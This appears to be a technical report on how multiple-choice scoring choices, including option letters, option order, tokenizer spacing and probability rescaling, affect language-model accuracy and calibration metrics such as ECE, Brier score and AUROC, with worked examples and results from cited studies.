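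On 100 science questions, GPT-2 and a small version of InstructGPT scored close to 25%. GPT-3 did better, but only about half as well as Codex and the largest InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on code and on following instructions. Worked examples in the prompt helped consistently across models. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code teaches symbol binding because programs constantly use names to stand for other things. But training on code was not enough by itself, since CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, did no better than GPT-2.

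### Preferences for a letter or a position

Models that can link letters to options may still favour certain letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The question was which type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options were heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini chose A, heat, which is right. When heat was moved to B, C and D in turn, the model still chose A. Heat received option probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and the option at A received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Each pair adds up to 1, so the model split its probability between the right answer and whichever option was at A. A test that used only the original order would have marked the item correct.

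Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, measured the effect on whole test scores. They moved every right answer in MMLU to the same letter and recorded each model's accuracy, in per cent:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
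| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B was 14 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo with the options in their original order, but ahead of it when every right answer was at A. The favoured letter differs between models, so no single arrangement of the options removes the bias for all of them.

In an ordinary list, A is also the first option, so a model that favours A may be favouring the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two by changing the labels. They grouped questions by the letter of the right answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with the labels in a scrambled order such as B, D, A, C, and 1.0 with no labels. They concluded that the letters were the main cause, and that position effects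 were real but irregular. Removing the labels usually lowered accuracy, so it is not a remedy.

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) got a different result by counting how many answers changed. One test reversed the labels and left the options in place, while another reversed the order of the options and kept each option's label attached to it. For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, reversing the options changed more answers in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, 31% of GPT-3.5's answers changed when the options were reversed and 24% when the labels were. The two studies are compatible because moving the options can change many answers without favouring any particular letter.

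### Correcting for the bias

An evaluator who only wants to know what the model thinks of the options can leave letter and position tied together and ask each question in more than one order. If the model simply prefers A, its letter stays the same and its chosen option changes. If it prefers "At two", the option stays the same and the letter changes. Most models do some of both, as in these invented figures for the ferry item:

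| Option | Original order | Reversed order | Product, rescaled | Original order, label prior divided out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At nine | A: 0.45 | D: 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| At noon | B: 0.17 | C: 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| At two | C: 0.34 | B: 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| It did not leave | D: 0.04 | A: 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The model chooses "At nine" in the original order and "At two" in the reversed one. Wei and colleagues combine the orders by multiplying each option's two probabilities. "At nine" gets 0.45 × 0.13 = 0.059 and "At two" gets 0.34 × 0.57 = 0.194, so the combined answer is "At two". With GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this raised accuracy by about 2.5 points over the average accuracy of the two orders used separately.

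The rescaled product makes a poor measure of confidence. It counts the model's preference for each option twice, which is why "At two" ends up at 0.69 although its probabilities in the two orders average only about 0.46. Taking the square root of each product before rescaling gives 0.48 and leaves the ranking unchanged. (Temperature scaling, a common way of correcting overconfidence, adjusts probabilities by a similar operation.)

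Zheng and colleagues estimate the model's preference for each letter and divide it out. Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's fixed preference for that letter, called its prior, times its belief in the option standing there. The evaluator takes a small sample of the questions, typically 5%, and proceeds as follows:

1. Ask each sampled question in *k* orders, where *k* is the number of options, moving every option along by one place each time. Each option then stands at each letter exactly once.
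2. For each letter, average its log-probability over the *k* orders. Every letter has held every option, so the options contribute equally to all the averages, and any remaining differences come from the letters.
3. Apply the softmax function to the averages to get the prior for that question, then average the priors over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior and rescale.

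In symbols, if *p<sub>j</sub>* is the observed probability of letter *j* and *b<sub>j</sub>* its estimated prior, the corrected probability of the option at *j* is

*q<sub>j</sub>* = (*p<sub>j</sub>* / *b<sub>j</sub>*) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> / *b*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p<sub>k</sub>* / *b<sub>k</sub>*)

Suppose the estimated prior in the ferry example is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. Dividing the original-order figures by these priors gives 1.13, 0.57, 1.70 and 0.40. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the last column of the table. The same correction gives "At two" 0.44 in the reversed order, so the two orders now agree almost exactly. They agree because the example was built to fit PriDe's assumption, which real models fit less well.

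PriDe needs no answer key. With four options and a 5% sample, it adds 15% to the number of forward passes, compared with 300% for asking every question in four orders. Zheng and colleagues found that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, and that the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two. A prior estimated on one subject also worked reasonably well on others, although accuracy could drop slightly when the subjects were very different.

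### What the corrections change

Ok and colleagues tested both corrections on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, including the middle-school part of RACE. They started from a common measure of bias, which is how unevenly a model's answers are spread over the letters when each option has appeared at each letter equally often. They proved that this unevenness equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order of the options, and the positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread over the letters.

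Suppose one model changes which option it picks on 40% of questions when the options are reordered, and its answers to those questions are 40% A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. A second model changes its pick on 80% of questions, with a more even split of 32.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 17.5%. The remaining questions contribute equally to every letter, so both models' answers overall are 31% A, 27% B, 23% C and 19% D. A measure based on those totals rates the models as equally biased, although the second changes its pick on twice as many questions.

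PriDe reduces the skew but leaves the flip rate almost unchanged. Multiplying the probabilities from two opposite option orders removes about a third of the flips and some of the skew. The next table shows the consequences on benchmarks with at least three options.

| Correction | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter for the right answer | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
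|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Product of two orders | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then product | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

For someone comparing models, adding a second option order therefore helps more than PriDe, and combining the two narrows the gap between letters further. But the last column shows that when the product stopped an answer from flipping, the model settled on a wrong option about two times in five. That option was usually the one it had already chosen most often.

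The product also leaves some of the letter bias in place. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so each option's score includes the model's bias for both letters in its pair. With the prior from the ferry example, the outer options get 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 and the inner ones 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which mildly favours the middle of the list. If a model strongly favoured A and D, the product would still favour the outer options.

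The option probabilities from a single order give some warning that an answer will flip when the options are reordered. Ok and colleagues measured the gap between the top two probabilities in the original order. In a typical case, there was an 85% chance that a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen question that didn't. More accurate models also flipped much less often.

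Option order seems to matter less for the most capable recent closed models. Ok and colleagues asked three closed models for one-letter replies to 535 MMLU questions. GPT-6.1 Sol changed 1.6% of its answers when the options were reordered and 1.7% when the identical prompt was repeated. GPT-5.6 Terra changed 6.7% and 6.2%. Only the cheaper GPT-6 Luna changed clearly more answers after reordering (21.0%) than after repetition (16.8%). Because these models can answer the same prompt differently, an evaluator needs to repeat some prompts unchanged before attributing a changed answer to option order.

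### The space before the letter

Most tokenizers have separate tokens for "C" and for "C" preceded by a space. An evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probability of the token that includes the space, or end it with "Answer: " and read the probability of the bare letter. The full text is "Answer: C" either way, and published evaluations use both methods.

*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2025) compared the two choices on MMLU with 15 models. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, for five of them.

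| Model | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space with letter | ECE, bare letter | ECE, space with letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 63.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3 | 58.0 | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.4 | 57.8 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3 | 82.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9 | 83.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Keeping the space with the letter raised accuracy for all 15 models and lowered the calibration error for 12. It also changed the top-ranked model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. On other datasets the difference was sometimes much larger, reaching 11.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. Keeping the space probably helps because the tokenizer produces the token with the space when it processes "Answer: C" as a whole, so that is the form the model was trained on.

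The effect persisted with worked examples, with parentheses around the letters and in five other languages. It disappeared when the labels were numbers, because the tokenizer always separates the space from a digit. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend tokenizing the space together with the letter and comparing models only under that setting. Their results support this for accuracy, but calibration improves less reliably in instruction-tuned models. For Gemma 3 4B Instruct, confidence and accuracy were about 20 points apart under either setting.

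They also report that the space mattered more than shuffling the options, which changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by only about a point. Option order can still change individual answers without much effect on overall accuracy. A random shuffle leaves the right answers spread over all four letters, so gains on some questions offset losses on others.

### Letters and full text on reading tasks

Two studies compared the formats directly on reading tests. Robinson and colleagues used 500 questions from the middle-school part of RACE, with five worked examples in the prompt. In *Arkios*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) tested their model of the same name, a small base model trained on English and Nepali, on all 900 Belebele questions in both languages. Random guessing would score 25% on both tests.

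| Test | Model | Letters | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, middle school | GPT-3 | 50.2% | 57.2% |
| RACE, middle school | InstructGPT | 89.6% | 66.8% |
| RACE, middle school | Codex | 89.2% | 67.0% |
| Belebele, English | Arkios | 23.6% | 38.7% |
| Belebele, Nepali | Arkios | 24.0% | 30.6% |

The RACE figures for full text are each model's best result under three length rules, which gives that format a slight advantage. InstructGPT and Codex still scored more than 20 points higher with letters than with full text, while GPT-3, the model they were made from, scored 7 points lower with letters. The further training also raised their full-text scores by about 10 points, so it improved more than symbol binding. Better symbol binding is still the most likely reason that their scores with letters rose much more.

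The Arkios result shows how misleading a letter score can be for a weak model. An evaluator who saw only the 24.0% would conclude that the model understands no Nepali. But the model scored just as low on the same questions in English, which made up most of its training data. This suggests that the answer format caused the low scores. With full-text scoring, the model scored above chance in both languages.

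In *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected*, Alhazmi and Jiang (2026) tested models on ReCAM. In this test, the model reads a news article and fills a gap in a short summary with one of five abstract words. They describe three ways to score it: inserting each word in the gap and reading its probability there, appending each word to the end of the text, or listing the words with the labels 0 to 4 and scoring the labels. If a model reads from left to right, the probability of a word inserted in the gap cannot reflect anything after it. In "The ___ and the risks", for example, the last three words would not affect the probability.

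Alhazmi and Jiang say that labels worked best, but they publish accuracy only for labels. Without worked examples, GPT-4o mini scored 65.8% and Gemma 2 9B 64.8%, while Vicuna 7B scored 24.5% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.9%, against 20% for guessing. ELECTRA, a much smaller model, reached 85.9% after training on the task. They conclude that most large language models struggle with abstract meaning, but trouble with the labels is at least as plausible an explanation for the two lowest scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored 67% on MMLU with letters, so its near-chance result here may be a poor measure of its reading. Full-text scores would have helped to show which explanation is right.

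### Which format suits which model

Whether to score the letter or the full text of each option depends on the type of task as well as the model. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, without worked examples. Letters did better on tests made of questions, averaging 63.6% on MMLU against 40.1% for full text. Full text did better on tests that ask for the continuation of a text, with 70.8% on HellaSwag against 34.4% for letters. Strong models can still do well with letters on continuation tests, as PaLM 2 did in Wei and colleagues' experiments, scoring about 91% on HellaSwag with labelled options.

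None of the eight tests in that comparison used passages. RACE and Belebele consist mainly of questions about a text, so they should behave more like MMLU, and the RACE results for InstructGPT and Codex are consistent with this. It is harder to say whether gap-filling tests such as ReCAM would do the same.

Choosing a format for each question based on the question's grammar does not work well. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on human judgements of which format suited a question, and average accuracy on OpenBookQA was 17 points lower than with the better single format. A classifier trained on the models' results raised accuracy by about 7 points on PIQA, but its input included the index of the answer as well as the question and options. If that index identifies the correct answer, the classifier could have learned to pick whichever format led to it, so the gain is weak evidence that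 a single format underestimates the models' ability.

Wiegreffe and colleagues recommended scoring letters for instruction-tuned models and full text for base models. That division is too simple for newer base models. Qwen 2.5 72B, a base model, had the highest MMLU score in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison, using letters and no worked examples. A better criterion is symbol binding, the model's ability to match each letter to its option. An evaluator can test it by running about 100 questions with the options in four rotated orders, which takes about 400 forward passes.

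If the model usually chooses the same option when the options are reordered, letter scoring is the better choice for a reading test. The passage should come first, the space should be kept with the letter, and the evaluator should use at least two option orders. If the model usually chooses the same letter, as GPT-3 did with the pizza and the French beans, the evaluator should use full-text scoring. Many small models will fall between these cases, and publishing both scores is safer for them. BoolQ needs no letters, because the evaluator can compare "yes" and "no" directly. In any format, the most probable letter may still differ from the answer the model would write out in full.

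## Measuring whether probability matches correctness

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs to know the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most current benchmarks already provide both. But the result also depends on which probabilities the evaluator includes, how the evaluator groups them, and which questions are in the test, so "calibration error" can mean different things in different papers.

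### The chosen option or every option

Most calibration figures concern only the option that the model chose. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for every confidence level *c*,

*P*(the chosen option is right | its option probability is *c*) = *c*

Another definition also covers the options that the model rejected. A model is calibrated over all options if, for every *c*,

*P*(an option is right | its option probability is *c*) = *c*

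In the ferry example, calibration of the chosen option uses only the 0.72 for "At two". Calibration over all options also uses the 0.08, 0.16 and 0.04, so options given 0.16 should be right 16% of the time. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) also describes stricter versions. One applies the condition to each label separately. Another applies it to the whole set of probabilities at once, which is impractical to test because most combinations would have few or no examples.

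Measuring the gap between probability and accuracy for the chosen option alone gives a different figure from averaging the gap over all options. Suppose a model always puts 0.7 on its chosen option and 0.1 on each of three others, and its choice is right 55% of the time. The gap for the chosen option is 0.15. If the other three options are each right 15% of the time, their gaps are 0.05 each, and the average over all four is 0.075. With ten options, if the chosen option's figures stayed the same and the other nine split the remainder equally, the average would be 0.03.

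Including every option can also hide an error completely. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) contrasts two questions on which a model gives option 1 a probability of 0.4. On the first, the other two options get 0.3 each, so the model chooses option 1. On the second, option 2 gets 0.6, so the model chooses option 2. Suppose there are equally many questions of each type, and option 1 is right on 30% of the first type and 50% of the second. Options given 0.4 are then right 40% of the time overall, which matches their probability, but the answers the model chose at 0.4 are right only 30% of the time.

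Some published results compare the probabilities of all the options with correctness, and others use only the chosen option. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the probabilities of all four letters, while *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plots only the selected answer, so their plots are not directly comparable. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses all options in its charts but only the most probable one in its calibration error, so its charts and error figures are not directly comparable either. The choice of definition can also reverse the ranking of correction methods. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) cites work in which one method did better than another on the chosen option but worse when the researchers measured each class separately.

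Evaluators also differ in whether they rescale the probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines confidence in two ways: as an answer letter's original probability and as its share of the total probability on valid letters. Its main results use the second, rescaled version. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that the original probabilities gave misleading calibration results because they depended heavily on whether the model had recognized that it should answer with a label.

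On BoolQ, a model's probabilities can mislead even when they are well calibrated for the chosen option. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8 on every question, answers "yes" to half of them and "no" to the rest, and is right on 90% of the "yes" answers and 70% of the "no" answers. It is calibrated overall because it is right 80% of the time, but its "no" deserves less trust than its "yes". For this reason, *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) argues for requiring calibration separately for each predicted label. The requirement matters less when the answers are letters assigned to options in random order, since "B" then has no fixed meaning.

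From here on, calibration refers to the chosen option and its rescaled probability unless stated otherwise.

### Three measures applied to ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. It gets three right in each group.

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups of answers called bins:

ECE = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> (*n<sub>b</sub>* / *N*) × |accuracy<sub>*b*</sub> − mean confidence<sub>*b*</sub>|

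Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The answers at 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.6, so their gap is 0.3, and the answers at 0.6 have no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

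Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*c<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)²

At a probability of 0.9, each right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and each wrong answer adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 2.85, and dividing by the 10 answers gives a Brier score of 0.285.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The evaluator pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts ties as half:

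AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 6 pairs, lower confidence in 6, and equal confidence in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6 + 12/2) / 24 = 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The next table compares these results with two other sets of confidences for the same ten answers.

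| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five answers, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.285 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 for the right answers, 0.95 for the wrong ones | 0.39 | 0.361 | 1 |

Stating 0.6 every time gives a perfect ECE and improves the Brier score, but it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The confidences in the last row separate them perfectly, even though the 0.95 given to wrong answers is far too high. Calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones are different properties, so an evaluator has to report both.

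The Brier score responds to both. Lane gives a standard way to split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared version of the calibration gap, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For the original ten answers, reliability − resolution + uncertainty is 0.045 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.285. Stating a probability of 0.6 for every answer reduces reliability to 0 and leaves resolution at 0, so the total falls to 0.24.

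The uncertainty term is also a useful baseline, because it equals the Brier score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. For a model that is right 95% of the time, that baseline is about 0.05, so a Brier score of 0.05 would not show that its confidence is informative. Stating 0.5 every time gives a score of 0.25, whatever the accuracy.

Brier scores also come in several versions. Some evaluators add up the squared errors of all the options, and others divide that sum by the number of options. For the same prediction on the ferry item, the squared error of the chosen option alone is (0.72 − 1)² = 0.078, the sum over all four options is 0.112, and dividing that sum by four gives 0.028.

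### Reading the two diagrams

A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. With confidence on the horizontal axis, points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence. The ten answers give one point at (0.9, 0.6), well below the diagonal, and one at (0.6, 0.6), on it. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes points above the diagonal as overconfident, which would be right if the axes were swapped, so it helps to check the axes first.

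Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's mean confidence rather than its midpoint, which can mislead when most of the bin's answers lie near one edge. A point far from the diagonal may represent only three answers, but readers can't tell this unless the diagram shows the counts. On a four-option test, the chosen option can't have a probability below 0.25, so it is normal for the left side of the diagram to be empty.

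The diagram shows the direction of the error, which ECE leaves out. Lane describes a signed version of ECE in which positive and negative gaps cancel. If it is closer to zero than the ordinary ECE, the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Comparing average confidence with accuracy over a whole test, as Liusie and colleagues did when they reported a 5% gap, treats all the answers as one bin and can miss such errors.

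A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among a model's most confident answers (the risk) against the share of answers kept (the coverage). Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, builds it by sorting the answers from most to least confident and calculating the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. If the confidence score is useful, the curve starts low and rises to the model's overall error rate at full coverage.

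The two models from the start of this report each got 70 of 100 questions right. The one that gave every answer a probability of 0.99 has a flat curve at 30% risk, because equal probabilities leave no basis for keeping one answer over another. The other gave 60 answers a probability of 0.9 and got 54 of them right, so its risk is 10% at 60% coverage, rising to 30% at full coverage. Its AUROC is 0.79.

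The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, with lower values better. A more accurate model tends to have a lower AURC even if its confidence is uninformative, because its whole curve is lower. For a practical decision, the risk at a chosen coverage, or the coverage at an acceptable risk, is easier to use. An accuracy-rejection curve shows the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of answers discarded.

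### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with probability 0.62, of which 36 are right, and 50 with probability 0.68, of which 29 are right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall between 0.6 and 0.7. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10.

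Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of answers. Equal widths often leave some bins almost empty, and Lane reports that equal counts give less biased estimates, although some bins may then be very wide. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* uses ten bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten of equal count, and Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) use twenty of equal count in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) adds SmoothECE, which estimates accuracy with a smooth curve instead of bins.

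Small samples usually make ECE too high. Even a perfectly calibrated model will get more or fewer right answers in each bin than its confidence implies, and ECE counts every difference as an error. For confidences near 0.7 and ten answers per bin, the expected gap from chance alone is about 0.11. With 90 answers per bin, as when Belebele's 900 questions are split into ten equal bins, it is still about 0.04. The same model therefore gets a lower ECE on a larger test, which Lane lists as a weakness of the measure.

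An evaluator can estimate the upward bias in expected calibration error (ECE) by simulation. For each answer, the evaluator randomly draws "right" with a probability equal to the stated confidence, and "wrong" otherwise, then calculates the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows which values a perfectly calibrated model would produce on a test of that size. Bootstrapping recalculates the ECE on random resamples of the real answers. It shows how uncertain the result is but does not remove the upward bias.

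### Pooling datasets and changing the questions

When an evaluator pools several datasets, the largest can dominate the result. Suppose a model is overconfident by 0.02 throughout a dataset of 9,000 questions and by 0.20 throughout one of 1,000. The pooled ECE is 0.038, while the average of the two datasets' ECEs is 0.11. If the model is overconfident on one dataset and underconfident on the other, the errors can also cancel within a bin. Kadavath and colleagues gave five datasets equal weight in one of their pooled results, which keeps the largest from dominating but still allows errors to cancel.

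Pooling datasets can also inflate AUROC. Suppose a model states 0.9 on 100 questions from an easy dataset, of which it gets 90 right, and 0.5 on 100 questions from a hard one, of which it gets 50 right. Its confidence never varies within a dataset, so the AUROC for each is 0.5. Over the pooled questions, the AUROC is 0.74. The model's confidence distinguishes the easy dataset from the hard one but doesn't help identify the wrong answers within either. Evaluators should therefore report each dataset separately before giving any combined figure.

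Accuracy and AUROC depend on which questions are used, even within one dataset. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that GPT-4o had an accuracy of 85% and an AUROC of 0.85 on 5,000 short-answer trivia questions. The researchers selected 336 of these questions evenly across confidence levels, which raised the share of low-confidence questions. On this subset, GPT-4o's accuracy was 63% and its AUROC was 0.78.

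The number of options also affects calibration error. Kissling and colleagues found much higher errors on FACTOR, a test with four options per question, than on BEAR, a set of factual statements with up to 60 options each. When they cut part of BEAR to five options, models with similar accuracy had nearly the same error on both tests. A lower ECE on RACE than on BoolQ could therefore be partly due to RACE having four options instead of two.

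### Confidences bunched together

A low ECE is least informative when all the confidences are close to the model's overall accuracy. In Phalod's experiments, TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, answered about 28% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly under the per-token average, barely above guessing. Its ECE was 0.080, the lowest of any model on that dataset, but its AUROC was 0.484, so its confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

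Averaging log-probabilities over tokens tends to compress a model's confidence into a narrow range. Kissling and colleagues averaged over whole sentences and found that the confidence of OPT-1.3B, a small base model, never exceeded 0.5. They warn that this compression can make calibration error artificially low for models with low accuracy. For accurate models, it raises calibration error, because their confidence stays low even when they are right.

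Tied confidence scores limit where a threshold for discarding answers can be set. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to write its confidence as a number while classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The model used only eight values, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%. Reaching 98% meant discarding 39.7%, because the answers in between all had the same confidence.

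Ties also affect the area under an accuracy-rejection curve. Many programs join the curve's points with straight lines, as if thresholds existed between them, but Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps. One method they tested asks the model four times and uses the agreement between its answers as confidence. Changing from lines to steps moved it from first place to last among five methods. The area for the method based on token probabilities stayed at 0.723, since those probabilities rarely tie. Evaluators who save option probabilities should keep enough decimal places to avoid creating ties, because rounding 0.996 and 0.9999 to two places turns both into 1.00.

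### Log-likelihood scores as confidence

With full-text scoring, the evaluator also has to choose which score to treat as confidence. In the three-option example, the winning option's rescaled score ranged from 0.40 to 0.95 depending on the rule, and only the plain sum gives true probabilities.

The per-token average instead describes how predictable a typical token is, because its exponential is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In the ferry example, "At two" had a probability of 0.2 and an average log-probability of −0.80. If the model were certain to write a full stop next, adding the full stop to the option would raise the average to −0.54 but leave the probability at 0.2. Rescaling the scores to sum to 1 doesn't fix this, even though Qian and colleagues call the right option's rescaled share its "conditional answer probability". Dividing by length also shrinks the gaps between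 scores, so confidence will tend to be lower on questions with long options, even if the model prefers one option just as strongly.

The preprint *Evaluating Log-Likelihood for Confidence Estimation in LLM-Based Multiple-Choice Question Answering* compared the raw log-likelihood, the length-normalised log-likelihood and the softmax probability on four benchmarks. No method was best on all four. Length normalisation could improve calibration significantly but sometimes reduced accuracy. The raw and softmax scores always gave the same answers because softmax doesn't change the ranking of a question's options.

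Softmax probabilities measure confidence better than raw scores do, even though both pick the same answer. Suppose the options score −20 and −30 on one question, and −3.0 and −3.1 on another. The winning raw score is higher on the second question, so that answer looks more certain. But the winning softmax probability is above 0.999 on the first question and 0.52 on the second, which better reflects how clearly the model preferred its choice. Raw scores depend too much on the length and wording of the options to be a good guide to confidence across questions.

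Phalod's results show how much the choice between the plain sum and the per-token average can matter. Both scores in the table are softmax probabilities, and the last two columns give the error rate among the most confident half of the answers.

| Model and dataset | ECE, sum | ECE, average | AUROC, sum | AUROC, average | Error in top half, sum | Error in top half, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
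| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.155 | 0.166 | 0.753 | 0.555 | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 0.216 | 0.119 | 0.693 | 0.557 | 30% | 46% |
| TinyLlama, ARC-Challenge | 0.336 | 0.080 | 0.537 | 0.484 | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.252 | 0.123 | 0.742 | 0.593 | 26% | 39% |

TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaging cuts the ECE by roughly half or more in three of the four rows, but the plain sum has the higher AUROC in every row. An evaluator who used only ECE to choose a score for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model would pick the average. Of the half of its answers ranked most confident, 46% would then be wrong, compared with 30% with the sum.

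The error rates do not measure the quality of the confidence alone, because the sum and the average can choose different answers and Phalod reports accuracy only for the average. Using the average, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 60.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, and its confidences had a Brier score of 0.268. Stating a confidence of 0.602 for every answer would have scored 0.240, which is better.

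## Checking that the score reads the model's answer

Rescaling can make a score look normal even when the model was likely to write something other than an option letter. In the ferry example, replies that didn't start with one of the four letters had a total probability of 0.25. Depending on how those replies continued, the model's overall probability of answering C was between 0.54 and 0.79, so the rescaled 0.72 is a fair summary.

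With an option mass of only 0.01, the same 0.72 could mean that the model's probability of answering C is anywhere from 0.0072 to 0.9972. Both ranges assume that a reply beginning with the letter C gives C as its answer, which also needs checking.

### First tokens and written answers

Chat models often open with a phrase such as "Sure" before they answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this makes letter scoring pick a different option from the one the model goes on to write. They told six instruction-tuned models to answer MMLU questions with only one letter and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. The table shows five of the models.

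| Model | Questions with different answers | Accuracy, letter scoring | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

The two methods can have similar accuracy even when they choose different answers to some questions. For Mixtral, they disagreed on 9% of the questions, but their scores are less than half a point apart.

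Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, but letter scoring still recorded an answer to each. On questions from American opinion surveys, where refusals were common, the disagreement reached 66% for the same model. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the disagreement for five of the six models but did not remove it. When the prompt included a format example ending in "Answer: C", letter scoring recorded C as Llama 2 70B's choice about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

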